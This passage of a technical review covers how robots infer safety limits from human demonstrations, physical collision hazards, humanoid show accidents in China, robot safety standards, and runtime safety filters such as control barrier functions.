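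A single task was enough when the team specified the kind of limit and the program only had to find the threshold. In one test, the hidden limit was a maximum speed of 0.75, and after ten rounds the program's estimate was off by 0.006. When the team added random noise to the demonstrators' actions, the program no longer found the exact limit, but the resulting policy earned more reward than the demonstrators and was equally safe.

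Recovering an arbitrary limit exactly takes far more data. Kim and colleagues' condition for doing so requires as many distinct demonstrators' policies as there are combinations of state and action. Even the ten-cell grid above, with four possible moves per cell, would need 40 policies. Each of those policies must also have given up some reward because of the limit.

They consider it unnecessary to recover the limits exactly, because a robot only needs accurate limits in places it might go in pursuit of a reward. They prove that with enough example tasks, the robot will be nearly as safe as the demonstrators on new tasks of the same kind. But this guarantee is an average over tasks, so a robot that is safe on common tasks but dangerous on a rare one could still meet it.

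### Limits that hold on average

Demonstrators sometimes break their own rules, or appear to because of sensor errors. Suppose the cup passes within 10 cm of the seated person's hand in 5 of 100 demonstrations. A strict limit that fits all the demonstrations has to allow these close passes. A soft constraint can instead count each one as a violation and allow an average of 0.05 violations per attempt.

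*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for learning such limits. The method keeps the policies from earlier rounds and raises the cost of their behaviour while holding the demonstrators' average cost within the budget. It gives little weight to policies that closely resemble the demonstrations, because otherwise it would push the cost of the same behaviour both up and down.

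On four simple simulated tasks, the mean squared error between the learned and true costs was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for an earlier method. The team also used recordings of drivers on German motorways to learn a cost that depended on a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. Compared with two other methods, the new method gave a high cost to fewer of the combinations that drivers had used. This is a weaker test than the simulations because nobody knows the drivers' true limits.

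A soft constraint limits only an average, so it still allows rare dangerous attempts. In the cup example, the robot can pass close to the person's hand in the 5% of attempts where that earns the most reward. These passes could be fast shortcuts, even though the demonstrators' close passes may have been harmless slips at low speed.

### Staying where demonstrators have been

A simpler approach treats the region the demonstrations cover as safe and everything outside it as suspect. It doesn't need a reward or an explanation of why demonstrators avoided something. *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) combined this idea with a cloned policy.

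Their program fits a boundary around the demonstrated states at each moment of the task. A function g(x) is positive inside the boundary, zero on it and negative outside. The robot follows its cloned policy only while

g(x) > λ‖u‖

where u is the command the policy wants to give and λ is a safety factor. Large commands therefore require more distance from the edge. When the robot gets too close, a recovery policy takes over. It makes a tiny random movement and checks whether g has gone up. If so, it continues in that direction, and if not, it goes the other way. Near the edge these movements shrink towards zero, so a robot that can't recover stops.

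The team tested the method on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to follow a red line on a piece of gauze. A motorised platform moved the gauze unpredictably, which had not happened in the demonstrations. An attempt counted as a collision if the tool strayed more than 4 mm from the line.

| Outcome | Cloned policy alone | With recovery policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 24% | 52% |
| Stopped early | 0% | 36% |
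| Collided | 76% | 12% |

Collisions fell by 84%, but a collision here meant losing the line, not hitting tissue or a person. More than 50 demonstrations came from a program that replayed a fixed movement, so the result is weak evidence about human caution. The recovery policy probably helped partly by reducing distribution shift, because it kept returning the robot to situations that the cloned policy had been trained for. This would also explain why the robot completed more than twice as many attempts.

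Caution reduced performance more in a simulated pushing task. The recovery policy cut collisions by 83%, but the robot completed only 65% as many attempts as without recovery, and the average attempt took 1.50 seconds instead of 0.13.

Lee and colleagues prove that the robot never breaks a limit if two conditions hold. The estimated region must contain no unsafe states, and the scene must come to rest after each command, so that a small command causes only a small change. The moving gauze didn't meet the second condition, and a person at the table wouldn't either. If the person reaches for the cup, the distance between their hand and the robot shrinks even when the robot's command is zero.

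Demonstrations can also limit where reinforcement learning searches. In *Constrained-Space Optimization and Reinforcement Learning for Complex Tasks*, Tsai, Xiao and colleagues (2020) recorded ten human demonstrations of a stitch used to make stent grafts, which are fabric tubes with metal supports. At each moment, the policy had to stay within one standard deviation of the average human position. In simulation, it found a path of 21 cm, compared with 24 cm for the best human path, and its turns were gentler.

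The corridor was narrow where the demonstrators moved similarly and wide where their movements varied. Tsai and colleagues interpret a narrow corridor as a sign that the movement needs precision, but people may also move alike out of habit. The width doesn't measure danger either. If the positions follow a bell curve, about a third of the demonstrated positions lie outside the corridor on any one axis.

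Peng and Billard infer limits from both the shortcuts that demonstrators declined and distance from the demonstrations. In one of their tasks, a robot has to reach a target without passing close to or over some cups. Their program generates paths that earn more reward than the demonstrations and forbids the points on those paths that are farther than some threshold from every demonstrated point. The designer has to choose the threshold. If it is zero, almost every point that nobody demonstrated is forbidden, while a large threshold could let the robot pass much closer to the cups than any demonstrator did. Peng and Billard acknowledge that this choice is difficult but consider some choice of this kind unavoidable, because infinitely many limits can explain the same demonstrations.

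### Recent work on unsafe data and uncertainty

Many methods of inverse constraint learning need examples of unsafe behaviour, either from trial and error or from an existing dataset. Zhang and colleagues instead generate these examples in a learned model. Their program learns from the demonstrations how the robot responds to commands, then makes small random changes to the demonstrators' actions and predicts the result. If a changed sequence would have earned more reward, the program treats it as probably forbidden.

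On five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the learned limits committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than those from the main earlier method, which also used 200,000 steps of potentially unsafe data. In one task with a four-legged robot, violations fell from 82 to 15 steps per 1,000. Even 15 would be far too many if the forbidden area contained a person. The predictions also become less reliable further from the demonstrations.

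*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) combines expected reward and estimated safety in the value of each action. This makes the robot less conservative, but it can also lead the robot to take a step that may be unsafe when the expected reward is high.

Another improvement is to choose which demonstrations to collect. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses a Gaussian process to estimate the boundary of the forbidden region and show where that estimate is uncertain. The program picks an uncertain point on the boundary and requests a demonstration that starts on one side of the point and ends on the other, so that the shortest safe path should bend around it.

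For a simulated quadcopter, the resulting limits correctly classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points, compared with 94.2% when the starts and goals were random. The team reports that the method also did better than random choice on a real seven-jointed arm with a physical obstacle, but gives no accuracy figure because the arm's seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

An optimisation program computed the demonstrations for that arm. Programs also produced the demonstrations in the experiments by Kim, Lee and Zhang and their colleagues. Such experiments are useful tests because the true limit is known, but most of the programs optimise for exactly the reward that the learning method assumes. People get tired, misjudge distances and care about things the reward leaves out, so the methods may be less accurate with human data.

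### Limits that depend on the demonstrator's body

Even with perfect demonstrators, the inferred limit may not be the one they had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who never hits a tree, but also never gets so close to it at such speed that a crash is inevitable. Neither situation appears in the demonstrations, so a learner can't use them to tell the two apart. For an idealised version of inverse constraint learning, the paper proves that the inferred limit covers both.

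A limit inferred from what demonstrators avoid applies while there is still time to stop, provided the robot moves in the same way as the demonstrator. It can be dangerous if the robot brakes more slowly. A hand moving at speed v and braking at a rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 1 m/s, a human arm that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm, while a heavy robot arm that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 cm. A limit learned from the human arm would let the robot approach to within 10 cm of someone at that speed, and by then it couldn't avoid hitting them. Demonstrations by remote control avoid this problem because they record the robot's own movement.

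### Dangerous or never needed

Inverse constraint learning can interpret a detour correctly only if its reward function captures what the demonstrator wanted. If the reward function includes only time, but the person also wanted to spare a sore shoulder, the program may infer that the space above shoulder height is forbidden. Gaurav and colleagues assume a known reward because it is difficult to tell whether someone is obeying a limit or pursuing a different goal. They also expect that if demonstrators perform poorly, their method will infer false limits that make the poor performance look optimal.

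Equipment can cause the same mistake, as when the joystick in Li and colleagues' study forced demonstrators into detours. The researchers note that a blocked view or a lack of precision can also keep competent operators from taking the best route.

The opposite error is more dangerous. A single demonstration through A marks that cell as allowed, even if the person was careless and got lucky. Suppose carrying a hot cup over someone's forearm causes a burn once in 1,000 times. If demonstrators did this in 100 recordings, there would be a 90% chance that none showed a burn, in which case the program would learn that the movement is allowed.

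Demonstrations give no evidence of some hazards because avoiding them takes no extra time or effort. If a path beside the person's face is no faster than the one the demonstrators took, they declined no shortcut by avoiding it. A method that infers limits from declined shortcuts would therefore not forbid that path, and a later task may make it worthwhile. Treating only the demonstrated region as safe would rule it out, along with many harmless movements that the demonstrators didn't need.

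More varied tasks can resolve some of these cases. If people carry empty cups over the forearm but take hot coffee around it, the program can learn that the contents matter, as long as the recordings include what each cup holds. The robot can also use uncertainty estimates to detect where it lacks evidence, and slow down or keep away. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* turns limits learned with the method from Kim and colleagues into a function that a safety filter can use. A safety filter changes or blocks a policy's unsafe actions while the robot runs. A later section covers filters for limits that engineers specify by hand.

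A robot can also ask people directly whether, for example, it may carry a hot cup over someone's arm. One such question could replace many demonstrations, but people may approve of a risky habit if it has never hurt anyone they know. The robot could instead request another demonstration, but the most informative ones pass as close to the limit as possible, which is unacceptable when the obstacle is a person rather than a box.

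## What demonstrations leave out when people are near

The most useful demonstrations for keeping a robot arm away from people would include many near misses, but nobody can responsibly record those. Recordings also don't show what the demonstrator was paying attention to, or how hard a heavier, stiffer arm would hit someone with the same movement.

### Missing bystanders and near misses

Most of the demonstrations described so far show one person and perhaps an object. The tennis recordings that Cheng and colleagues used show how a player swings, but not how the player holds back when someone walks onto the court. One exception is the humanoid that learned both to block an opponent's punches and to strike back.

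Teams often keep only successful recordings, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did for their simulated hand, and this removes more of the useful material. If the seated person bumps the demonstrator's elbow and the cup spills, the team may leave that recording out of the training data, although it would have shown how a person reacts when something goes wrong.

Demonstrations will capture few surprises even if someone sits at the table for every recording. Suppose the person suddenly reaches across the table once in 500 placements. A set of 1,000 recordings would then contain two such reaches on average, with a 14% chance of containing none. Two examples can't cover the different speeds, heights and directions from which a hand might arrive, so the policy mostly has to extrapolate. The same kind of distribution shift makes cloned policies drift, but here the person causes the unfamiliar situation,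 even if the robot has made no errors.

The mismatch can also grow after training. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, point out that most humanoid policies stay frozen once deployed, and that their performance can degrade with new users, tasks and surroundings, or as the robot's body changes. A robot tested around adult engineers may later work near a toddler or someone using a wheelchair, while its sensors drift and its joints wear.

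Recordings with two people have a subtler problem, because both people help to avoid the collision. Suppose two people walk straight towards each other and each moves 0.4 m to the side, so they pass with 0.8 m between their centres. A robot that copies one of them learns to move 0.4 m. If the next person it meets is reading a phone and doesn't move, their centres will be only 0.4 m apart, which is less than the width of many people's shoulders. The robot will hit that person even though it copied its half of the manoeuvre correctly.

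### Attention that leaves no trace

A person carrying hot coffee past a guest notices whether the guest has seen the cup, and this can determine how the person moves. Most recordings don't include what the person noticed.

Suppose that in 90 of 100 recordings the guest was watching, and the demonstrator's hand passed at 0.6 m/s. In the other ten the guest was looking away, and the demonstrator slowed to 0.2 m/s. If the policy can't detect where the guest is looking, both cases look the same to it. Behaviour cloning with a squared error then settles on the average:

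0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 m/s

The policy passes an inattentive guest almost three times as fast as the demonstrators did. The average error over the whole dataset is still small, because the policy is off by only 0.04 m/s in 90% of the recordings.

A camera that shows the guest's face would help if the ten slow recordings are enough for the network to connect the turned head with the lower speed. An eye tracker on the demonstrator would record what they looked at. Neither would show whether the demonstrator was ready to react. As long as nobody walks in, someone who is listening for footsteps and prepared to stop moves in much the same way as a careless person. Their movements differ only when something happens, and the data don't include those moments.

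### Rare injuries in an average score

Reinforcement learning can in principle teach caution that the demonstrations don't contain, if the designer adds a penalty for hurting someone. But the algorithm maximises average reward, which rare events barely change.

Suppose a successful placement adds 1 to the score, an injury subtracts 10, and a faster movement injures someone once in 10,000 attempts. The injuries lower the average score by 0.001. If the faster movement also raises the success rate from 95% to 95.2%, that adds 0.002, so training selects it even if the slower movement would never injure anyone.

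A penalty above 20 would in theory reverse that preference, but a training batch of 200 attempts has only a 2% chance of including an injury. The algorithm gets no signal about injuries from the other 98% of batches, however large the penalty.

Testing has the same difficulty. To be 95% confident that the injury rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 attempts without an injury. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a thousand robots each placing 100 cups a day would injure about ten people daily.

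### The same movement in a heavier, stiffer body

People often bump into each other and rarely do any damage. This depends heavily on the physical properties of their bodies, which a robot does not gain by copying their movement.

A moving hand has kinetic energy E = ½mv², where m is its effective mass, the mass a person would feel if it hit them. This is less than the mass of the whole arm because the joints give way, and it changes with posture and direction. At 1.5 m/s, an effective mass of 2 kg carries 2.25 joules and one of 4 kg carries 4.5 joules. If a robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kg copied a human arm with an effective mass of 2 kg, it would have to slow to about 1.06 m/s to carry the same energy.

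Gears can invisibly add to a robot's effective mass. With N:1 gears, a motor's rotor spins N times as fast as the joint it drives, and its resistance to acceleration is multiplied by N² at the joint. If N is 100, a rotor with a moment of inertia of 0.00001 kg·m² acts like 0.1 kg·m² at the joint. This adds 0.4 kg of effective mass at a hand half a metre away.

Peak force also depends on stiffness. In the contact model behind the ISO/TS 15066 limits, it is F = v√(μk), where v is the relative speed, μ is the reduced mass of the robot and the body part, and k is the stiffness of the contact. Suppose a soft arm and a rigid arm each hit a free forearm at 1.5 m/s. If the soft arm gives way as easily as the forearm, the combined stiffness is half what it is with the rigid arm.

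| | Soft arm, 2 kg | Rigid robot arm, 4 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | 2.25 J | 4.5 J |
| Combined effective mass μ | 1 kg | 1.33 kg |
| Contact stiffness k | 20,000 N/m | 40,000 N/m |
| Peak force on the forearm | 212 N | 346 N |

The specification allows 320 newtons for a brief knock to the forearm. With the same movement, the soft arm stays within this limit but the rigid arm exceeds it. These masses and stiffnesses are illustrative, and a light, padded robot could hit with less force than a person wearing a heavy watch.

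The two arms also behave differently after the first instant of contact. A person who unexpectedly touches someone usually relaxes or pulls back within a fraction of a second. Many learned policies instead output target angles, and a simple controller pushes each joint towards its target with a torque that grows with the remaining distance:

torque = K × (target angle − actual angle)

Suppose K is 100 newton-metres per radian, the hand is 0.5 m from the joint, and someone's chest stops the hand while the target keeps moving at 1.5 m/s. After 0.3 seconds, the target is 45 cm ahead of the hand, or 0.9 radians. The torque is then 90 newton-metres, which presses the hand against the person with 180 newtons, above the 140 that the specification allows for pressing on the chest. The force keeps rising until the motor reaches its limit or the policy changes the target. The original recording contains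 no example of easing off on contact, because the demonstrator's hand met nothing.

### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts kicked a boy in the abdomen at an amusement park in the Urumqi Botanical Garden, in China's Xinjiang region. The strongest account, *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), describes a spinning kick that left the boy crouching in pain. There was no rigid barrier, and many children were watching from close by.

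The boy seems not to have been seriously hurt. His mother said so, according to *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI accidents. TVB News's *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) also reports no serious injuries, and that his parents went to the police. The organisers said he did not need to stay in hospital, according to Kowal's *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (2026).

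Several outlets identify the machine as a Unitree G1, the model used in many of the experiments described earlier, but the AI Incident Database lists it only as "likely" a G1.

Accounts of the cause differ. Kowal writes that the robot was apparently running a pre-programmed sequence when the boy came within its range. RT en Español, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) the parents' complaint that staff were controlling the robot. Both could be true, since an operator can press a button that starts a stored routine. According to the AI Incident Database, the exact cause was not established.

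None of these sources shows how the movement was produced. A learned policy may have been tracking a recorded human kick, or engineers may have written the sequence by hand. The incident is therefore not evidence that training on human demonstrations hurt the boy, but it is a good example of natural-looking movement that was unsafe. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* called it "a perfect roundhouse kick", and imitating a martial artist more closely would not have stopped the robot from hitting the boy.

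### Other accidents at robot shows

A more serious injury happened on 12 November 2025 at the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, where a five-year-old girl was standing with her kindergarten class around a robot. The Chinese outlet Ziniu News (紫牛新闻) interviewed her mother and the museum for *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). According to the mother, who watched the museum's surveillance footage, the robot took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun, and its foot struck the girl's upper lip. The girl needed three stitches and eventually lost four baby teeth. Nine months later, she had undergone five laser treatments for the scar.

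The museum told Ziniu News that the operator, who worked for an outside company, had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. It described the session as practice, not a scheduled public show. The family replied that there was no barrier or warning line. They had repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications, training records, the robot's operating logs and an investigation report, but had received none.

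A marketing manager at the operating company confirmed to China Newsweek that Unitree had made the robot. The magazine also reported that science museums often buy such robots and have them developed further for shows, so Unitree may not have designed the kick. Nothing published shows whether the movement came from a recording of a person.

The girl stood still while the robot closed the gap with two steps forward, so a safe distance measured from its starting point would not have protected her. An audience has to stay outside the whole area the robot can reach during the routine, including anywhere it might walk by mistake.

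In a third case, in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its planned path at a shopping centre in Chengdu and moved towards the crowd. China Newsweek reports that it knocked over an elderly person in the front row, who suffered soft-tissue bruising. There was no physical barrier here either. The hazard was where the robot went, and measures of body style and of tracking error relative to the pelvis don't capture that.

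One reported accident involved a robot copying a person directly, but the evidence is weak. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, describes a G1 that was mimicking someone's movements when it kicked an engineer and caused him pain. If the summary is right, the robot worked as intended, but the engineer was standing where the copied kick landed. Another AI-generated entry, OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), reports that a dancing robot hit a child in the face with its arm, did not detect the child and continued its routine.

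Shows are where the public most often encounters robots that perform large, fast human movements, and the number of shows is rising quickly. China Newsweek quoted an estimate that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025, with a forecast of more than 10 billion for 2026. If the number of shows grew tenfold and the risk per show stayed the same, there would be ten times as many injuries.

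The manager of one amusement park told the magazine that anyone who could afford a robot could enter the business. Staff at that park must clear people away before any large movement, and each show has an operator and a safety officer. But the manager said there was no common standard and such precautions depended entirely on each operator's discipline.

### Does human-like movement warn people or mislead them?

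People predict what others will do next. If a robot reaches for a cup the way a person would, a seated guest may guess earlier where its hand is going and move out of the way. This is the best argument that natural movement could itself improve safety.

Experiments on coordination give some support to the idea that clear signals matter more than resemblance to a person. Anca Dragan and colleagues reported in 2015 that purely functional movement, planned only to reach the goal and avoid obstacles, could make it harder for people to work with a robot. Movement that matched people's expectations worked better, and movement designed to reveal the robot's intention worked best. In the hallway experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people settled earlier on how to pass when the robot signalled a side, even though it had wheels and no human-like body. Both studies measured coordination, and neither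 shows that fewer people got hurt.

Human-like movement can also suggest awareness that the robot doesn't have. Suppose the recordings show people turning their heads towards someone before reaching past them. A robot trained with a style reward will tend to turn its head too, even if its cameras are off or its policy doesn't use the images. A guest assumes the robot has noticed them, so they stay put. If this delays their reaction by half a second, a hand approaching at 1.5 m/s comes 75 cm closer in that time.

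Tashiro and colleagues' small study weakly suggests this effect, because its robot arm seemed more intelligent when it paused for longer, even though the longer pauses involved no extra calculation.

Much stronger evidence shows that people can trust robots too much in general. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a room, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot in the apparent emergency, although half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The robot was not a humanoid, so people can overtrust a robot that doesn't move like a human. The experiment doesn't show whether human-like movement would make overtrust worse.

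People also attribute intentions to robots after an accident. One commenter quoted by NDTV wrote that the robot in Urumqi knew exactly what it was doing, and another blamed the boy for not moving when everyone else did. Comments under a viral video are weak evidence about how spectators behave, but the second commenter assumes that a child can tell when a robot is about to kick. A human performer would normally look at the audience and stop if a child came too close, and children have learned to rely on that.

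A direct test would have the same robot approach people with human-like movement in some trials and plain movement in others. The robot would move at a harmless speed and not react to them. People should step aside earlier if human-like movement makes them safer, and leave less room or wait longer to move if it misleads them. The result may also depend on experience, because someone who works beside the robot every day can learn what it fails to detect, while a visitor to a science museum can't.

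A movement that no person would make can be a clear signal. In September 2026, Agility Robotics presented a humanoid designed to work close to people (*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, Claims Journal, 2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A warehouse worker recorded with motion capture would never do this, so a motion prior trained on such recordings would penalise it. Yet kneeling gives the robot less far to fall, and anyone can see that it has stopped walking. Even so, people can misread the movement, as Tangermann's headline does by describing it as fear.

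A robot's movements can also harm people without physical contact. TVB News mentions an elderly woman in Macao who went to hospital after a robot startled her. A robot that moves smoothly and quietly might be more likely to startle someone from behind than one that stomps.

### Standards for robots that have to balance

If someone cuts the power to an industrial arm, its brakes usually hold it still, but a standing humanoid falls over. When a 33 kg robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.6 m, it releases about 194 joules, more than 40 times the energy of the 4 kg arm in the earlier comparison. Only part of that would go into a person underneath, but standards written for machines that stay upright by themselves don't cover this hazard.

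The proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, sets out the gap.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their integration | Risks of a robot that moves around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that balance actively |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Industrial environments |

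The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, whether they use legs, wheels or something else. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute. A year later, an ISO committee was reviewing it as a committee draft. National standards bodies usually vote on a draft after that, and then ISO publishes the standard. DIN, the German standards institute, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a German and European standard. Until ISO publishes the final text, the requirements can change, and a manufacturer can't properly claim to comply with them.

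Publishing the draft would not settle the rules for shows like the one in Urumqi, because the draft covers only industrial environments. A related draft from ISO defines these as workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access. That definition excludes a botanical garden full of children and a home with someone sitting at the table.

The closest match for those places is the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), covers personal and commercial use outside industry and medicine. Its catalogue entry gives March 2026 as the publication date but still lists the document as unpublished. Even a current standard for the machine would not answer some of the questions the park manager raised with China Newsweek, such as whether operators need a licence.

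Most of the 121 studies in Sárosi's scoping review concern physical safety. The review found less work on cybersecurity and software, on standards and regulation, and on ethical and social questions. Research on physical safety has recently moved towards robots that combine several kinds of sensor to avoid collisions.

A scoping review maps what researchers have studied and does not measure how well their methods protect people. The review found that physical safety is the dominant topic, yet papers on learning from demonstrations seldom measure harm to people. A likely explanation is that different groups do the two kinds of work. Researchers on collision avoidance focus mainly on the person, while researchers on imitation mostly focus on the robot's movement and leave people out of the scene.

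The neglected areas can also have physical consequences. Someone who hacks into a robot can make it kick at any moment, even if its designers chose the training data carefully.

### Recording people together

Demonstrations near people are still important because some tasks require closeness or contact. A rule that keeps the arm 50 cm from everyone prevents most collisions but also stops the robot from handing someone a cup. People who pass cups to each other show where to hold the cup, which way to turn the handle, how fast to approach and when to let go. An engineer would find it hard to write all of this as reward terms.

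Noah Wiederhold and colleagues published the HOH dataset in 2023, with 2,720 handovers of 136 objects between pairs of people. It includes ratings of how comfortable the giver and receiver felt, so a robot could in principle learn to prefer handovers that people found comfortable. However, a receiver who feels comfortable can still be burned if the lid on a hot drink leaks, so comfort ratings don't fully measure safety.

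Recordings made with the robot itself solve more of the problems described above. For the SCAND dataset, Haresh Karnan and colleagues (2022) had operators drive two mobile robots by remote control among pedestrians, indoors and outdoors, for a total of 8.7 hours. The recordings show how the robots actually brake and turn, and how pedestrians react to a robot instead of another person. They still don't show what the operators were paying attention to, and 8.7 hours of careful driving is unlikely to contain many emergencies.

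For the cup task, a team could combine several sources of demonstrations. Operators could place the cup by remote control while a volunteer sits at the table, which would show ordinary behaviour, including how operators wait when the volunteer reaches for something. A padded dummy could replace the volunteer in recordings of sudden movements, although a dummy doesn't flinch or grab the cup. The policy would also need data on the volunteer's position and whether the cup is hot, because otherwise it could not connect the operator's caution to its causes.

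Robots in use could record the near misses that nobody can stage. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a working humanoid continuously produces images, force and touch measurements, successes, failures and human feedback, but that most robots discard much of this. If a warehouse robot stops 10 cm from a worker, its recording of the previous two seconds could be more useful than hours of motion capture from an empty studio. Keeping that recording raises questions of consent and privacy, since the worker didn't agree to be in a training set.

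Updating a robot from such recordings is also risky, because learning to handle one situation can damage what the network does in another. A robot that learns to pass a cup more smoothly might become slower to stop. Nguyen and colleagues propose restricting every update to a set of permitted changes, checked in a learned simulator and overseen by people. They found that existing systems do not explicitly guarantee that an update preserves safety-critical abilities, and that safeguards largely overlook changes to the robot's body. They therefore suggest measuring a safety-regression rate alongside how fast the robot adapts, but no standard benchmark for this exists yet.

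## Safeguards that act while the robot runs

A separate safeguard can still intervene if a robot never learned to stop for people, or became slower to stop after an update. Training only makes actions more or less likely. Suppose a policy keeps an arm carrying a cup at a safe distance from people in 99.99% of its decisions. At 20 decisions a second, it makes an unsafe one about every eight minutes. The 99.99% also holds only in situations like those in training.

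Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) write in *VLPSA* that a vision-language-action model trained on demonstrations receives no map of free space and has no way to enforce a limit in unfamiliar scenes. A safeguard outside the model checks each action against a stated limit just before the motors carry it out. Engineers can test this check without understanding the model, and it stays the same when they retrain the model.

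### How a safety filter corrects an action

A common kind of safety filter uses a function h(x) that is positive while the state x is safe and zero at the limit. Control engineers call it a control barrier function. At every step, the policy proposes a command u_policy, and the filter looks for the nearest command u that doesn't use up the remaining margin too fast:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

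The robot then executes u. The number α sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the filter does not change it.

Suppose the arm is moving straight towards the seated person's hand, and the designer wants a gap of at least 0.2 m. With d as the current gap, h = d − 0.2. If the person keeps still and the arm approaches at speed u, the gap shrinks at rate u, so the condition becomes

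u ≤ α(d − 0.2)

The table uses α = 2 per second and a policy that always asks for 0.6 m/s.

| Gap | Highest speed allowed | Speed executed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 |

From half a metre on, the arm slows in proportion to the margin that remains, so in theory it never crosses the limit.

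If the person's hand also moves towards the robot at speed w, the highest speed allowed falls to α(d − 0.2) − w. At a gap of 0.4 m and w = 1 m/s, that is −0.6 m/s, so the arm has to back away. If it can't, for instance because there is a wall behind it, no allowed command exists and the filter needs a fallback, such as an emergency stop.

### When the robot has to start braking

Industrial robots often use a simpler safeguard called speed and separation monitoring. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot brakes when that distance falls below

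S = v_h (t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + ½ v_r t_b

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the time the system needs to react, and t_b is the time the robot needs to brake. The person keeps walking during both periods. The robot moves at v_r until it reacts, then averages half that speed if it brakes evenly.

Suppose a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 1 m/s are heading towards each other, and the robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. The person covers 0.64 m before the robot stops. The robot covers 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.15 m while braking, so together they cover 0.89 m.

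| Change to the example | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.89 m |
| Robot moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes in 0.15 s | 0.49 m |
| Detecting the person takes 0.2 s longer | 1.41 m |
| Robot needs 1 s to stop | 2.36 m |

Designers then add a margin for sensor error and for body parts the sensor may miss, such as an outstretched arm. The rule suits a factory aisle better than a table, because the seated person's hand will often be within half a metre of the cup and the arm would spend most of its time waiting. For close work, designers can instead keep the robot slow and light enough to meet the contact force limits.

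### Limits built into the action space

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, tested a task very close to the cup example. Their policy, which they trained by reinforcement learning, could choose only among movements that respected the limits. They wrote each limit as c(q, x) ≤ 0, where q is the robot's joint angles and x is the person's pose, and turned it into an equation:

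c(q, x) + s = 0

The quantity s is the room left before the limit and must stay positive. At each step, the program calculates which joint movements keep the equation true, given how the person is moving, and the policy's output selects one. As s approaches zero, the range of movements towards the person shrinks. The same restriction applies in training and on the finished robot.

Researchers recorded a person moving near a table and replayed the movements in a simulator as an obstacle for the robot to avoid. A neural network estimated the distance between points on the robot and the surface of the person's body. The simulated robot averaged about nine collisions during 2 million training steps.

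On a real TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with two arms, the policy delivered a cup while a person looked at a phone and reached for things on the table. In 25 trials, there were no collisions, and the smallest gap averaged 18.5 cm. The robot succeeded in 96% of trials, meaning it spilled none of the granulated sugar used in place of water.

This is one of the few experiments in the field with a real person inside the robot's reach. But with 25 trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues also used motion capture to locate the person, and they state that the method needs perfect perception and a controller that follows commands accurately.

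### Filters on policies trained from demonstrations

Newer filters work with policies that others have already trained on demonstrations. Two studies from 2026 tested such filters on π0.5, a vision-language-action model, using SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that puts obstacles in the way of household tasks. Without a filter, the model hit the obstacles most of the time.

Wilkinson and colleagues' filter raised the share of attempts without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks with it. Their program maps occupied space from depth cameras, then calculates h by solving Poisson's equation with h set to zero on every obstacle. The value of h rises smoothly with distance from the obstacles, like a membrane pinned down at them and pushed up everywhere else.

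The program applies the limit to many points across the whole arm and enlarges the obstacles slightly to cover the spaces between those points. When the gripper picks something up, the program adds points around the object, so a held cup counts as part of the arm. In the simulated tests, about one attempt in 11 still ended in a collision. The filter also ran on a real Franka arm while people interfered with the arm's work.

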